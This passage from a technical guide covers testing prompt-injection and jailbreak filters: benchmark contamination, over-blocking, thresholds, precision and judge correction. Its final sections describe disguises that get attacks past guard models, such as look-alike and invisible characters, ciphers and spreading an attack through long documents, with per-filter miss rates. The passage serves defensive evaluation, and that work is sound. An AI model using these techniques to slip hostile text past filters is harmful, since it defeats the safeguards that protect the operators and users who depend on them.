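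Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from IBM, fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts or fitted too closely to their style, and that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be the better choice for a company that expects new attacks.

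Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because the proportion of attacks differs so much between the two groups of prompts. Young's source list doesn't quite add up, but his results are consistent with 800 attacks and 500 harmless prompts in the public group, and 135 attacks and 10 harmless prompts in the new one. A filter that blocked everything would score 61.5% on the public prompts and 93.1% on the new ones, so it would appear to handle new attacks much better. Its overall accuracy would be 64.7%, higher than that of seven of the ten guard models.

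Detection rates are more informative. The table shows rates calculated from Young's published percentages. They are ranges because he doesn't report how many of the ten new harmless prompts each model allowed.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public to new | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
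| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% to 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% to 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in both groups, but its accuracy fell 26 points because the new group contained few of the harmless prompts that it handles well. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was stable, catching about half of the attacks in both groups, but it blocked a third of the harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's detection rate did fall, from about nine attacks in ten to about one in three.

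### Whether the new prompts were also harder

The new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as date. Many of the public prompts are openly harmful requests or use a familiar jailbreak, while Young wrote most of the new ones as plausible professional requests, such as a question for a thesis or a company's security review. The guard models together got 96.8% of the business-framed prompts wrong. The new prompts would probably be harder even for a filter trained on neither set.

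Some of the new "attacks" may not be attacks. Young's examples include a customer who asks for a late refund because her grandmother has died, someone who asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a student revising the symptoms of poisoning for a toxicology exam. A guard model that blocks dangerous content should arguably allow all three. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for the labels, but kappa measures whether the labelers agreed, and they could have agreed on a rule that the guard models were never built to enforce.

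The three guard models that did best on the public attacks all detected at least 30 points fewer of the new ones. They come from three organisations, which could mean that the new prompts were harder for all models, or that all three had trained on similar public data. Young acknowledges that he cannot prove this contamination and that he may have favoured styles of attack he expected to work. The margin of error for his 145 new prompts is 8.2 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall.

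A better test of contamination would pair each public attack with a newly written one that has the same goal, technique and degree of openness. People who didn't know which was which would rate how obvious each one was. If a filter still caught many more of the public attacks, contamination would be a much more likely explanation. Young's study is good evidence that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to requests written in another style, but weak evidence about why.

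Young also found that Nemotron-Safety-8B, from NVIDIA, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses respectively. He regards this as a new way for guard models to produce harmful content. In most applications the user would never see that text, because the program reads only the verdict. The danger lies in how the program handles a missing verdict, so testers should count "no verdict" separately from "allowed" and "blocked".

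The instructions given to a guard model can also affect its accuracy. Across seven versions of the instructions, accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard and by 20.7 points for Google's ShieldGemma-2B. A tester should use the version that the application will use.

### Harmless texts that resemble attacks

A filter may learn that words such as "ignore" and "system prompt" are signs of an attack. It will then do well on everyday questions but block a training handout that explains prompt injection. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 38.3% of the 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

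They took 872 of these prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions, selected by topic, and wrote the other 600 themselves. Those 600 form eight groups of 75: security education, texts framed as security testing, attack analysis, guardrail design, policy discussion, harmless commands, fiction and role play, and technical documentation. The off-the-shelf filters also wrongly flagged many prompts in the full set: 18.0% for Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B, 21.6% for Protect AI's detector and 80.4% for DeBERTa-PI, another injection detector.

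Shire and Kim then added harmless texts of this kind to the training data. This removed almost all the false positives on prompts they had written themselves, but many remained on prompts from public collections. A vendor could therefore do well on an over-blocking benchmark by training on texts similar to the benchmark's, and still block real customers. This is a good reason to include attack-like messages from the organisation's own logs.

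Several kinds of harmless text deserve their own place in the set:

- Quoted malicious text. A customer may forward a scam email that claims to come from the shop and ask whether it is genuine. The customer wants help with the text and is not asking the assistant to obey it.
- Business documents. Fomin's detector wrongly flagged 17.4% of ordinary company emails, against 0.4% of a set of general questions and instructions. He also tried a language model as a judge, instructed to act as a security analyst. It caught 93% of indirect injections, but flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.
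- Long documents. Some filters split them into pieces and block the whole document if they flag one. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of pieces, and its errors are independent, it will block about 18% of documents that have 20 pieces.
- Structured text, such as tool results in JSON. Shire and Kim put some of their attack-like harmless prompts into JSON, surrounded them with other text or added an official-looking opening. Protect AI's detector flagged 45% of the results.
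- Mixed scripts. A customer may write a Greek name in an English sentence, or paste text from a PDF that contains invisible characters. Attackers use similar features to disguise their text, so a filter may treat them as suspicious.

SecureIQLab's product tests, which a later section covers, use eight scenarios for false positives.

### Results from over-blocking benchmarks

NotInject tests whether single words set off a filter. To build it, *InjecGuard* (2024) looked for words that are much more common in injections than in ordinary prompts, removed the irrelevant ones, and had language models write harmless sentences around the rest. The benchmark has 113 sentences with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

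*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested recent guard models on NotInject. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the harmless sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The rate rose from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from 0.9% to 2.7% for WildGuard. A single mistake changes the rate for a group by 0.9 percentage points, and Qwen3Guard and WildGuard each made five mistakes over all 339 sentences, so NotInject gives no reason to prefer either. ShieldGemma made none, but a guard built to detect harmful content may pass these sentences only because it doesn't check for injections, so a perfect score means little without a detection rate.

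XSTest tests for a different error, which is blocking safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. It suits filters for jailbreaks and harmful content better than filters for injection. Qi and colleagues report that DARWIN-Guard allowed 97.6% of XSTest's safe prompts and YuFeng-XGuard, another 2026 guard model, allowed 94.0%. On the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, DARWIN-Guard allowed 80.0% and YuFeng-XGuard allowed 59.0%. DARWIN-Guard allowed nearly 100% on six sets of ordinary harmless questions, so testing on those sets alone would have missed the problem. Qi and colleagues used OR-Bench, the third benchmark of this kind, only as training data.

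The same study shows that a tester who measures only detection could choose a guardrail that blocks most harmless prompts. DARWIN-Guard's training normally includes harmless prompts, some of them disguised in the same ways as the attacks. When Qi and colleagues left out all the harmless prompts, the model caught more attacks but allowed only 25.0% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts.

### A sample specification for the shop's assistant

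The test sets specified below are for an online lamp shop that operates in English, German and Polish. They contain 1,000 attacks and 3,700 harmless items. Most attack categories have at least 100 items because a rate measured on 100 separate attacks has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. With 25 attacks, the margin would be up to about 20 points, too wide to distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one.

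| Attacks | Count | Reason for the count |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 200 | 100 public attacks and 100 new ones matched to them, as a check for contamination; a gap of less than about 14 points could be chance |
| Indirect injection | 300 | the main route to a wrongful refund; 100 each in reviews, emails and tool results, because the filter may handle each differently |
| Attempts to extract instructions or customer data | 100 | a separate goal, on which detection rates can be unusually high |
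| Jailbreaks | 100 | embarrassing for the shop but less costly than fraud, so only enough for a separate rate |
| Multi-turn attacks | 100 conversations | slow to write, and single messages cannot stand in for them |
| German and Polish attacks | 200 | 100 in each language, rewritten from the English ones so that the results can be compared directly |

| Harmless items | Count | Reason for the count |
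|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer messages | 2,000 | false positives should be rare; at a true rate of 1%, the margin is about half a point |
| Ordinary reviews, emails and tool results | 600 | 200 of each, to match the three routes for indirect attacks |
| Quoted scams and security text | 200 | 100 of each; smart-lamp manuals also discuss passwords and system resets |
| Harmless commands and role play | 200 | 100 of each, such as "ignore my last message" or a request to answer as an interior designer |
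| Long manuals and policies | 100 | one false alarm can block a whole document, so errors should be common enough to measure with fewer items |
| Mixed scripts and pasted formatting | 100 | uncommon in the shop's traffic, but the same customers would be blocked repeatedly |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations | 100 | one for each multi-turn attack, of similar length |
| German and Polish messages | 400 | 200 in each language, to expose a filter that flags a language rather than an attack |

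The counts exclude duplicates and disguised versions of the same attack. The shop should report the false-positive rate on ordinary messages separately from the rate on texts that resemble attacks, because a combined rate would depend on how many attack-like texts the tester chose to include. The harmless set for an assistant used by programmers or security staff would need far more security text, because those users would send such text every day. Whoever tunes the filter needs a second, smaller collection with the same categories, made from different source texts.

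## Setting thresholds and calculating error rates

The same filter can flag many texts or few depending on its threshold, so a tester has to report how often it flags harmless texts as well as attacks.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

The error rates come from three fractions:

- Detection rate = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks
- False-positive rate = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts
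- Precision = attacks flagged ÷ all texts flagged

Papers also call the detection rate recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate.

If a filter gives more suspicious texts higher scores, lowering its threshold makes it flag more attacks and more harmless texts. Shire and Kim ran two off-the-shelf detectors at their built-in threshold of 0.5, then at a threshold chosen on validation data. The rates in the last column are for their harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and would be much lower for ordinary traffic.

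| Detector | Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attack-like harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.5 | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| Protect AI | 0.002 | 91.3% | 32.2% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.5 | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.986 | 88.7% | 69.4% |

The right threshold depends on how a detector's scores are distributed, so even one as low as 0.002 can be reasonable. When Shire and Kim trained one of their detectors five times from different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but performance barely changed. The false-positive rate that a threshold produces is therefore more informative than the threshold itself.

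Some errors remain at every useful threshold. In one run, that detector gave 32.1% of the attack-like harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also let through many attacks. *Confidently Wrong* describes a worse case, in which Protect AI's detector scored the harmless documents in two sets of indirect injections so high that holding false positives to 1% required the maximum threshold. At that threshold, the detector missed over 98% of the attacks. In the same study, a language model used as a judge failed because its threshold was in the wrong place. Its scores did separate attacks from harmless texts, so retuning the threshold would help the judge, though not the detector.

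### One attack in a thousand requests

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Attacks | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, a precision of about 9%. If a person spent two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 365 hours.

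For any share of attacks *a*, detection rate *D* and false-positive rate *F*:

precision = *aD* ÷ (*aD* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

When attacks are rare, precision depends far more on *F* than on *D*. A filter that caught all 1,000 attacks at the same false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this completely. The filter above is 99.0% accurate, but a filter that allows everything is 99.9% accurate. F1 combines precision and detection rate in one number:

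F1 = 2 × attacks flagged ÷ (2 × attacks flagged + harmless texts flagged + attacks missed)

The filter's F1 is 0.16 on this traffic. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, the same filter would flag 950 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless texts, and its F1 would be 0.97. An F1 from a balanced test is therefore of little use for predicting how the filter will behave where attacks are rare. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.988 in their test. They calculated that its precision would be 89.3% if one text in ten were an attack, 43.1% at one in a hundred and 7.0% at one in a thousand.

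A precision of 9% may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the shop's assistant ask the customer to confirm a refund, but it is a much bigger problem if each alarm ends the conversation. Few companies know how often people attack them, so it is sensible to calculate precision for several possible proportions of attacks in the traffic.

### Comparing two filters at the same false-positive rate

At two of the three thresholds in the table, Protect AI's detector caught more attacks than DeBERTa-PI while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts. DeBERTa-PI caught more attacks at the built-in threshold (94.4% against 85.8%), mostly because its default setting flags prompts more readily. A buyer who compared only detection rates at the built-in threshold would choose DeBERTa-PI.

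Chang and colleagues compared GuardrailAgent with other defences at default settings. GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks on ChatGLM3-6B and Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%, but the main results table gives weighted F1 scores without false-positive rates. If the test included about 1,440 jailbreaks alongside the 1,000 harmless prompts, the F1 scores imply that GuardrailAgent flagged roughly 1.5% of the harmless prompts and Llama Guard 4 almost none. Some of GuardrailAgent's lead may come from this more sensitive setting, but finding out how much would require rerunning the test.

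To compare two filters fairly, the tester first picks a false-positive rate the application can tolerate, then uses a set of harmless texts to find the threshold that gives each filter that rate. The tester keeps these thresholds fixed while measuring both filters' detection on the same attacks and their false positives on a second set of harmless texts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same harmless texts it used for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

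Some filters return only a verdict. When comparing two filters, if one has an adjustable threshold, the tester can set it to match the other's false-positive rate. If neither does, the tester can prefer the filter that catches more attacks and flags fewer harmless texts. If neither filter is better on both measures, the choice depends on how much harm a missed attack and a blocked customer each cause.

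Testers have to fix the false-positive rate in advance because it can change which detector performs best. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal states on twelve families of jailbreak. With thresholds set for 5% false positives on Llama 3, a detector called MTK caught an average of 74.2% of jailbreaks and a simple linear classifier caught 68.3%. With thresholds set for 1%, MTK caught only 17.4% and the linear classifier 41.6%.

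AUROC doesn't solve the problem. It needs no threshold, but it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones that no company would accept. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of jailbreaks, but caught only 0.2% of them when its threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate. Those attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama 2, MTK's detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found models that ranked attacks reasonably well overall but whose detection fell sharply at strict thresholds. Poorly calibrated scores are a suspected cause, but the paper didn't include a dedicated study of calibration.

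### The Gate AI evaluation

In their preprint *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) complain that vendors tune their thresholds separately for each public dataset and don't disclose them. When they collected published results for competing filters, the false-positive rate was the figure most often missing. They propose a better procedure and apply it to Gate, their own product.

The researchers combined 12,111 texts from 16 public benchmarks and divided them into five parts. They trained Gate on four parts and scored the fifth, repeating this until every text had a score from a version of Gate that hadn't trained on it. For all 16 benchmarks, they used the single threshold with the highest F1 among those with at most 1% false positives. For comparison, they also report the threshold with the highest F1 regardless of false positives.

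| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Highest F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

F1 is higher at the second threshold, even though four times as many harmless texts are flagged there. About 73% of the texts are attacks, so errors on harmless ones have little effect on F1, and a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4%. If one request in a thousand were an attack, Gate's precision would fall to about 9% at the first threshold and 2% at the second.

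To compare Gate with other products, Goehausen and Sousa reset its threshold so that its false-positive rate on a benchmark matches the competitor's published rate. This method is sound, but the published data are often insufficient to apply it. They compare Gate with Lakera Guard, a commercial guardrail, on seven benchmarks. The scores below are F1 in the first five rows and the share of harmless texts allowed in the last two.

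| Benchmark | Gate | Lakera Guard | False-positive rate used for matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 88.7% | 82.3% | 0.7%, published for Lakera |
| ILION-Bench | 83.9% | 80.9% | 29.5%, published for Lakera |
| GenTel, goal hijacking | 99.5% | 69.3% | 1%, assumed |
| GenTel, jailbreaks | 98.5% | 86.8% | 1%, assumed |
| GenTel, prompt leaking | 99.5% | 96.2% | 1%, assumed |
| NotInject | 97.3% | 87.6% | none |
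| WildGuard, harmless prompts | 98.6% | 82.6% | none |

Only the first two rows are true matches, and no business would run a filter that blocks 29.5% of harmless texts. The 30-point lead on goal hijacking depends on an assumed rate. In the last two rows, Gate flags fewer harmless texts, but a filter can do that by being less sensitive. That leaves a 6.4-point lead on deepset, which has 662 texts.

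Even that lead is uncertain, because Gate was trained on other texts from deepset, and Fomin's results show how much this can help. Lakera's scores come from other papers and are for the versions tested there. Goehausen and Sousa also set Gate's matched threshold on the same texts they then use to score it, which they admit slightly inflates its result.

Their results on BIPIA, the set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, show how much tuning to a single benchmark can raise a score. At the common threshold, Gate's F1 is 80.2%, behind the best competitor's 88.0%. When they reset the threshold on BIPIA's own 125 texts, Gate's F1 rises to 91.9%. For competitors other than Lakera, the results table includes a matched comparison only if resetting the threshold improves Gate's score. The text lists Gate's eight first places, three second places and one third place, but omits a fourth,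 a fifth and a seventh place in the table.

A buyer can reuse the procedure without trusting the ranking. The ranking would be more convincing if an independent tester ran both products on the same new texts.

### Confidence intervals and results with no failures

A filter that catches 95 of 100 attacks may have a true detection rate somewhat above or below 95%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For a measured rate *p* on *n* independent trials, the simplest version is:

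*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This gives 90.7% to 99.3% for 95 out of 100. The formula works badly when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Shire and Kim found one wrong label in a sample of 200, for which the formula gives a range starting below zero. They used the Wilson interval instead, which most statistics packages include, and got 0.1% to 2.8%. For 95 attacks out of 100, the Wilson interval is 88.8% to 97.8%, and for 950 out of 1,000, it is 93.5% to 96.2%.

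Uncertainty about the false-positive rate has a large effect on precision. If a filter flags 20 of the shop's 2,000 ordinary messages, its false-positive rate is 1%, with an interval from 0.65% to 1.54%. Across that interval, about 6% to 13% of alarms could be real in the example with 1,000 attacks among a million requests.

If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% bound on the true success rate is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, known as the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of no successes when the true rate is *p*, to 5% and solving for *p*. With no successes in 100 attacks, the bound is about 3%. To support a claim that wrongful refunds happen in fewer than 2% of attacks, the shop needs about 150 independent attacks without one, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test set, so it doesn't cover new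 kinds of attack.

### Why repeating a prompt adds little

If a filter returns the same score every time it sees a prompt, repeating the prompt adds no information. Suppose a tester sends 30 prompts ten times each to such a filter and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate for new prompts is about 10% (3/30), not the 1% (3/300) obtained by counting every repeat as a separate trial.

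When a model's replies vary, repeats carry some information. A rough formula for the number of independent trials is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of repeats of each prompt, and *r* is the correlation between results for the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent trials. Repeats are useful for a separate purpose, measuring how often one attack eventually succeeds over many attempts.

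Prompts with different wording aren't necessarily independent either. In one of the jailbreak families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, hundreds of prompts share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the text added at the end. They therefore built a second set with 850 different requests. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of the original set and 0.7% of the new one. The second set was needed to show that the first result generalised.

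A tester can calculate an interval for grouped trials with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. The middle 95% of those rates forms the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, drew whole papers in this way because comparisons within one paper were related. The method fails when no attack succeeds, because every draw then gives a rate of zero. In that case, the tester should use the rule of three, with the number of groups as the sample size.

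### Correcting an automatic judge

End-to-end tests often use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded. This judge can count a reply as a success when it sounds cooperative but contains nothing useful, or miss a harmful answer that comes with warnings. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that a widely used judge from HarmBench had marked as harmful, and found that only three gave harmful help someone could act on. Their criterion was stricter than the judge's, so the other 37 weren't necessarily errors by the judge's definition, but the researchers stopped treating its labels as a measure of harm.

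*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with the majority votes of human labelers on 596 replies. It recommends that papers report a corrected success rate and the judge's precision and recall on a hand-labeled sample.

The correction needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its specificity, the share of failures that it marks as failures. The rate the judge reports is a mixture of real successes it recognises and failures it mistakes for successes:

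reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge marks 100 of 1,000 attacks as successful, and a hand-labelled sample gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected success rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 5.9%. The judge identified about 53 of the 59 real successes and wrongly marked 47 failed attacks as successful.

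Small errors in the specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the 95% came from 100 hand-labelled failures, its confidence interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. With a specificity of 97.8%, the corrected success rate would be 8.9%, and with 90% it would be zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty and a method for choosing how many successes and failures to label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is weak, because the denominator in the correction approaches zero. Reusing one hand-labelled sample for several models assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them.

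When successes are rare, a simpler method works better. If the judge marks 100 of 1,000 replies as successes, a person should read those 100 and a random 300 of the other 900, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the person finds 53 real successes among the 100 and two among the 300, the estimate is 53 + 900 × 2 ÷ 300, or 59. Because 600 replies were not read, the range is about 55 to 75 successes among these 1,000 attacks.

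### Setting the threshold on live traffic

A collection of harmless prompts from the internet is a poor guide to the false positives a company will see. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts real users had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the model. After they reset the thresholds using other prompts from real users, it flagged 3.2% to 5.4%. The new thresholds also lowered average detection, for instance from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3, so the earlier detection rates were partly the result of thresholds that produced more false positives.

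Running the filter in log-only mode provides the same kind of data for one application. Suppose the shop logs 30,000 customer messages in three weeks and will accept a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which is 60 messages. Staff label the messages from the highest score down, setting attacks aside, until they have found 60 harmless ones. They then set the threshold just below the sixtieth harmless message's score.

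Skipping the labelling would put the threshold too high. If 30 of the 60 top-scoring messages were attacks, a threshold that flagged only those 60 would flag 30 harmless messages, half of what the shop can accept. It would also miss attacks that a lower threshold could have caught.

The shop then freezes the threshold and checks it on a fourth week. If that week brings 10,000 messages, the shop should expect about 20 false positives, though chance alone could produce anywhere from 10 to 30. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of injections in search results, also set its threshold on calibration data, allowing at most 0.5% false positives, and froze it before the test. The paper warns that this doesn't guarantee the same rate on new data.

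Setting a threshold for a lower false-positive rate requires more traffic. With 1,000 messages, the threshold for a 0.1% rate would depend on the score of a single message. The observation period should also include the shop's unusual days, such as a sale or a product recall, when customers write about different things. Reviews, emails and tool results need their own counts, and possibly their own thresholds.

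Live traffic usually contains too few known attacks to measure the detection rate, so the shop measures it by running its attack set at the frozen threshold. It reports the results for each kind of attack separately because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind, as MTK's average did on Llama 3.

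## Testing with disguised and reworded attacks

An attack set contains each attack in its author's wording, but an attacker can respell, reword or translate it, or spread it through a long document. A filter that catches the original may miss the new version. The change only helps the attacker if the application's model can still interpret the text, so these attacks depend on the filter and the model processing the same input differently.

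### Characters, languages, length and format

A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look identical but are different characters to a computer, so a word that mixes them may reach the filter as unfamiliar fragments. Large models are trained on so much misspelled and oddly formatted text that they can often still recognize the word. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreak methods, uses the term "mismatched generalization" for requests that look unlike a model's safety training. The gap between what the model can interpret and what its safeguards recognize can be wider with a separate filter because, as Hackett and colleagues point out, the filter's developers may train it on entirely different data from the main model's.

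Languages cause a similar gap. According to *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a guard model for Russian, developers train and evaluate published guardrails mainly on English. Russian attacks can also use Latin letters or text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports tests in eight languages of the two models that replaced Prompt Guard. The larger model's AUROC is 0.998 in English and 0.995 across languages. The smaller model's falls from 0.995 to 0.942 because its base model had no multilingual training.

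Turkish is not one of the eight languages. *When the Firewall Fails* (2025), a student paper from Claremont Graduate University, gives a second-hand account of a test by the Turkish retailer Trendyol in which a Turkish injection passed Meta's prompt filter. One phrase is not enough to estimate the detection rate, but it is a good reason for a Turkish company to run its own test.

Length matters because many filters can read much less text at once than the model they protect. Prompt Guard 2 reads 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning each one. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took attacks that each guard caught in a short prompt and spread the parts of each attack through a long text so that no segment looked suspicious alone. In one arrangement, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 60.5% of the long versions, or 49.5% if the segments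 overlapped. In another, it missed at least 99.5% even with overlapping segments.

The surrounding text also affected the result. Protect AI's detector caught every attack surrounded by a repeated placeholder but missed 92.3% of those surrounded by passages from *Pride and Prejudice*. A tester should therefore hide long attacks in realistic documents, such as the shop's own manuals. Zhou and colleagues tested only selected examples on main models, so these are the guards' miss rates, not end-to-end bypass rates.

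Text can also confuse a guard without confusing the main model by imitating the layout of the guard's prompt. This can happen when the guard is itself a language model, because it receives the text inside a different prompt from the main model's.

### Changing one thing at a time

If a tester translates an attack, misspells it and puts it in a long document all at once, the tester can't tell which change caused a miss. The procedure below separates the causes.

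1. Run the original attacks and keep those that the filter catches and that also work on the unprotected model. Report how many drop out, because the rest of the test covers only the ones that remain.
2. Apply one class of change to every remaining attack. In an indirect attack, change only the injected text and leave the document around it alone.
3. Send the altered attacks through the application's normal route and record the exact characters that reach the filter. A web form or file converter may remove a disguise on the way.
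4. Send the same altered attacks to the model with the filter off, and check whether they still achieve their goal.
5. Apply the same change to harmless texts and count how many the filter flags.
6. Start again from the originals for the next class. Combine changes only after testing each one alone.

Suppose the online shop keeps 300 attacks after step 1 and has 300 harmless texts. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

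| Change | Attacks the filter misses | Missed attacks that still work on the model | Harmless texts the filter flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Look-alike characters | 120 | 108 | 6 |
| Synonyms | 60 | 30 | 3 |
| Cipher | 285 | 9 | 3 |
| Typing errors | 6 | 6 | 90 |

The cipher reduces detection the most but produces only nine working attacks, because the shop's model usually can't decode it. Look-alike characters are the bigger problem. The shop should repeat step 4 whenever it changes its model, since a more capable model may decode the cipher easily.

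The filter seems to handle typing errors well, but it also flags 30% of harmless texts that contain them (last column), so it may be reacting to the errors and not to the attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, is a useful model for step 5 because it pairs risky examples of each disguise with harmless ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* similarly disguises both harmful and harmless texts in its training data.

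Detection starts at 100% in this procedure because the tester has removed every attack that the filter missed. To estimate detection over the whole attack set, the tester multiplies the share of original attacks caught by the share of those still caught after a change. If these are 90% and 60%, the filter catches about 54% of the full set after the change. The true figure could be a little higher, because a change can also make a previously missed attack easier to spot.

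Disguises may matter less than they seem to. Meta points out in its description of the original *Prompt Guard 86M* that an attack has to get past both the guard and the model, and that elaborate prompts written to defeat a model's safety training tend to be easier to detect. Step 4 tests this by measuring how many of the attacks that pass the filter still work.

### Six filters and twenty kinds of change

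Hackett and colleagues ran the largest published comparison of disguises against prompt-attack filters. They applied twelve character-level changes and eight word-level methods to 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. The character-level changes include look-alike letters, invisible characters, accents and reversed text. The word-level methods find the words that most influence the filter, then misspell them or replace them with words with similar meanings.

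The table shows the percentage of attacks each filter missed, averaged within each type of change. Protect AI says version 2 of its detector isn't meant for jailbreaks, and NVIDIA's filter detects only jailbreaks.

| Filter | Injections, unaltered | Injections, characters changed | Injections, words changed | Jailbreaks, unaltered | Jailbreaks, characters changed | Jailbreaks, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
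| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 41% | 72% | 63% | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% | 1% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% | – | – | – |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | under 1% | 70% | 3% | 0% | 73% | 13% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% | 0% | 92% | 36% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect (NVIDIA) | – | – | – | 13% | 73% | 65% |

The published attack success rates count every altered attack that the filter passed, including those it would have missed without the alteration. Microsoft's and Meta's filters have similar rates for injections with changed characters, but Microsoft's already missed 41% of the original injections. Changing the characters lowered detection by about 31 percentage points for Microsoft's filter and about 70 for Meta's. The word-level methods barely affected Microsoft's detection of jailbreaks. The differences for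 injections are approximate because the rates for unaltered attacks appear to come from a larger set of 650 attacks that still included jailbreaks.

Meta's filter missed most attacks with altered characters but very few with altered words, while version 2 of Protect AI's filter did much better against altered characters than altered words. An average over all twenty changes would hide this difference, and so would a test that used only one type of change.

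Results also varied widely among the character-level changes. One method, which hides text in invisible characters attached to an emoji, evaded every filter every time. Excluding that method, Protect AI's version 2 missed an average of about 13% of attacks across the other eleven changes, no more than it missed when attacks were unaltered. Deleting random characters was the least effective change and made almost no difference. The filters missed 27% of the resulting injections, compared with 24% of unaltered ones on average.

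A word-level method can also get an attack past a filter by changing what the attack asks for. In one published example, the method replaced "sensitive" with "specific" in a request for information about a patient. The new request is milder, so it's debatable whether the filter was wrong to allow it. This is another reason to test each altered attack on the model. Hackett and colleagues placed the filters in front of GPT-4o-mini, and a current model would probably understand more of the disguises.

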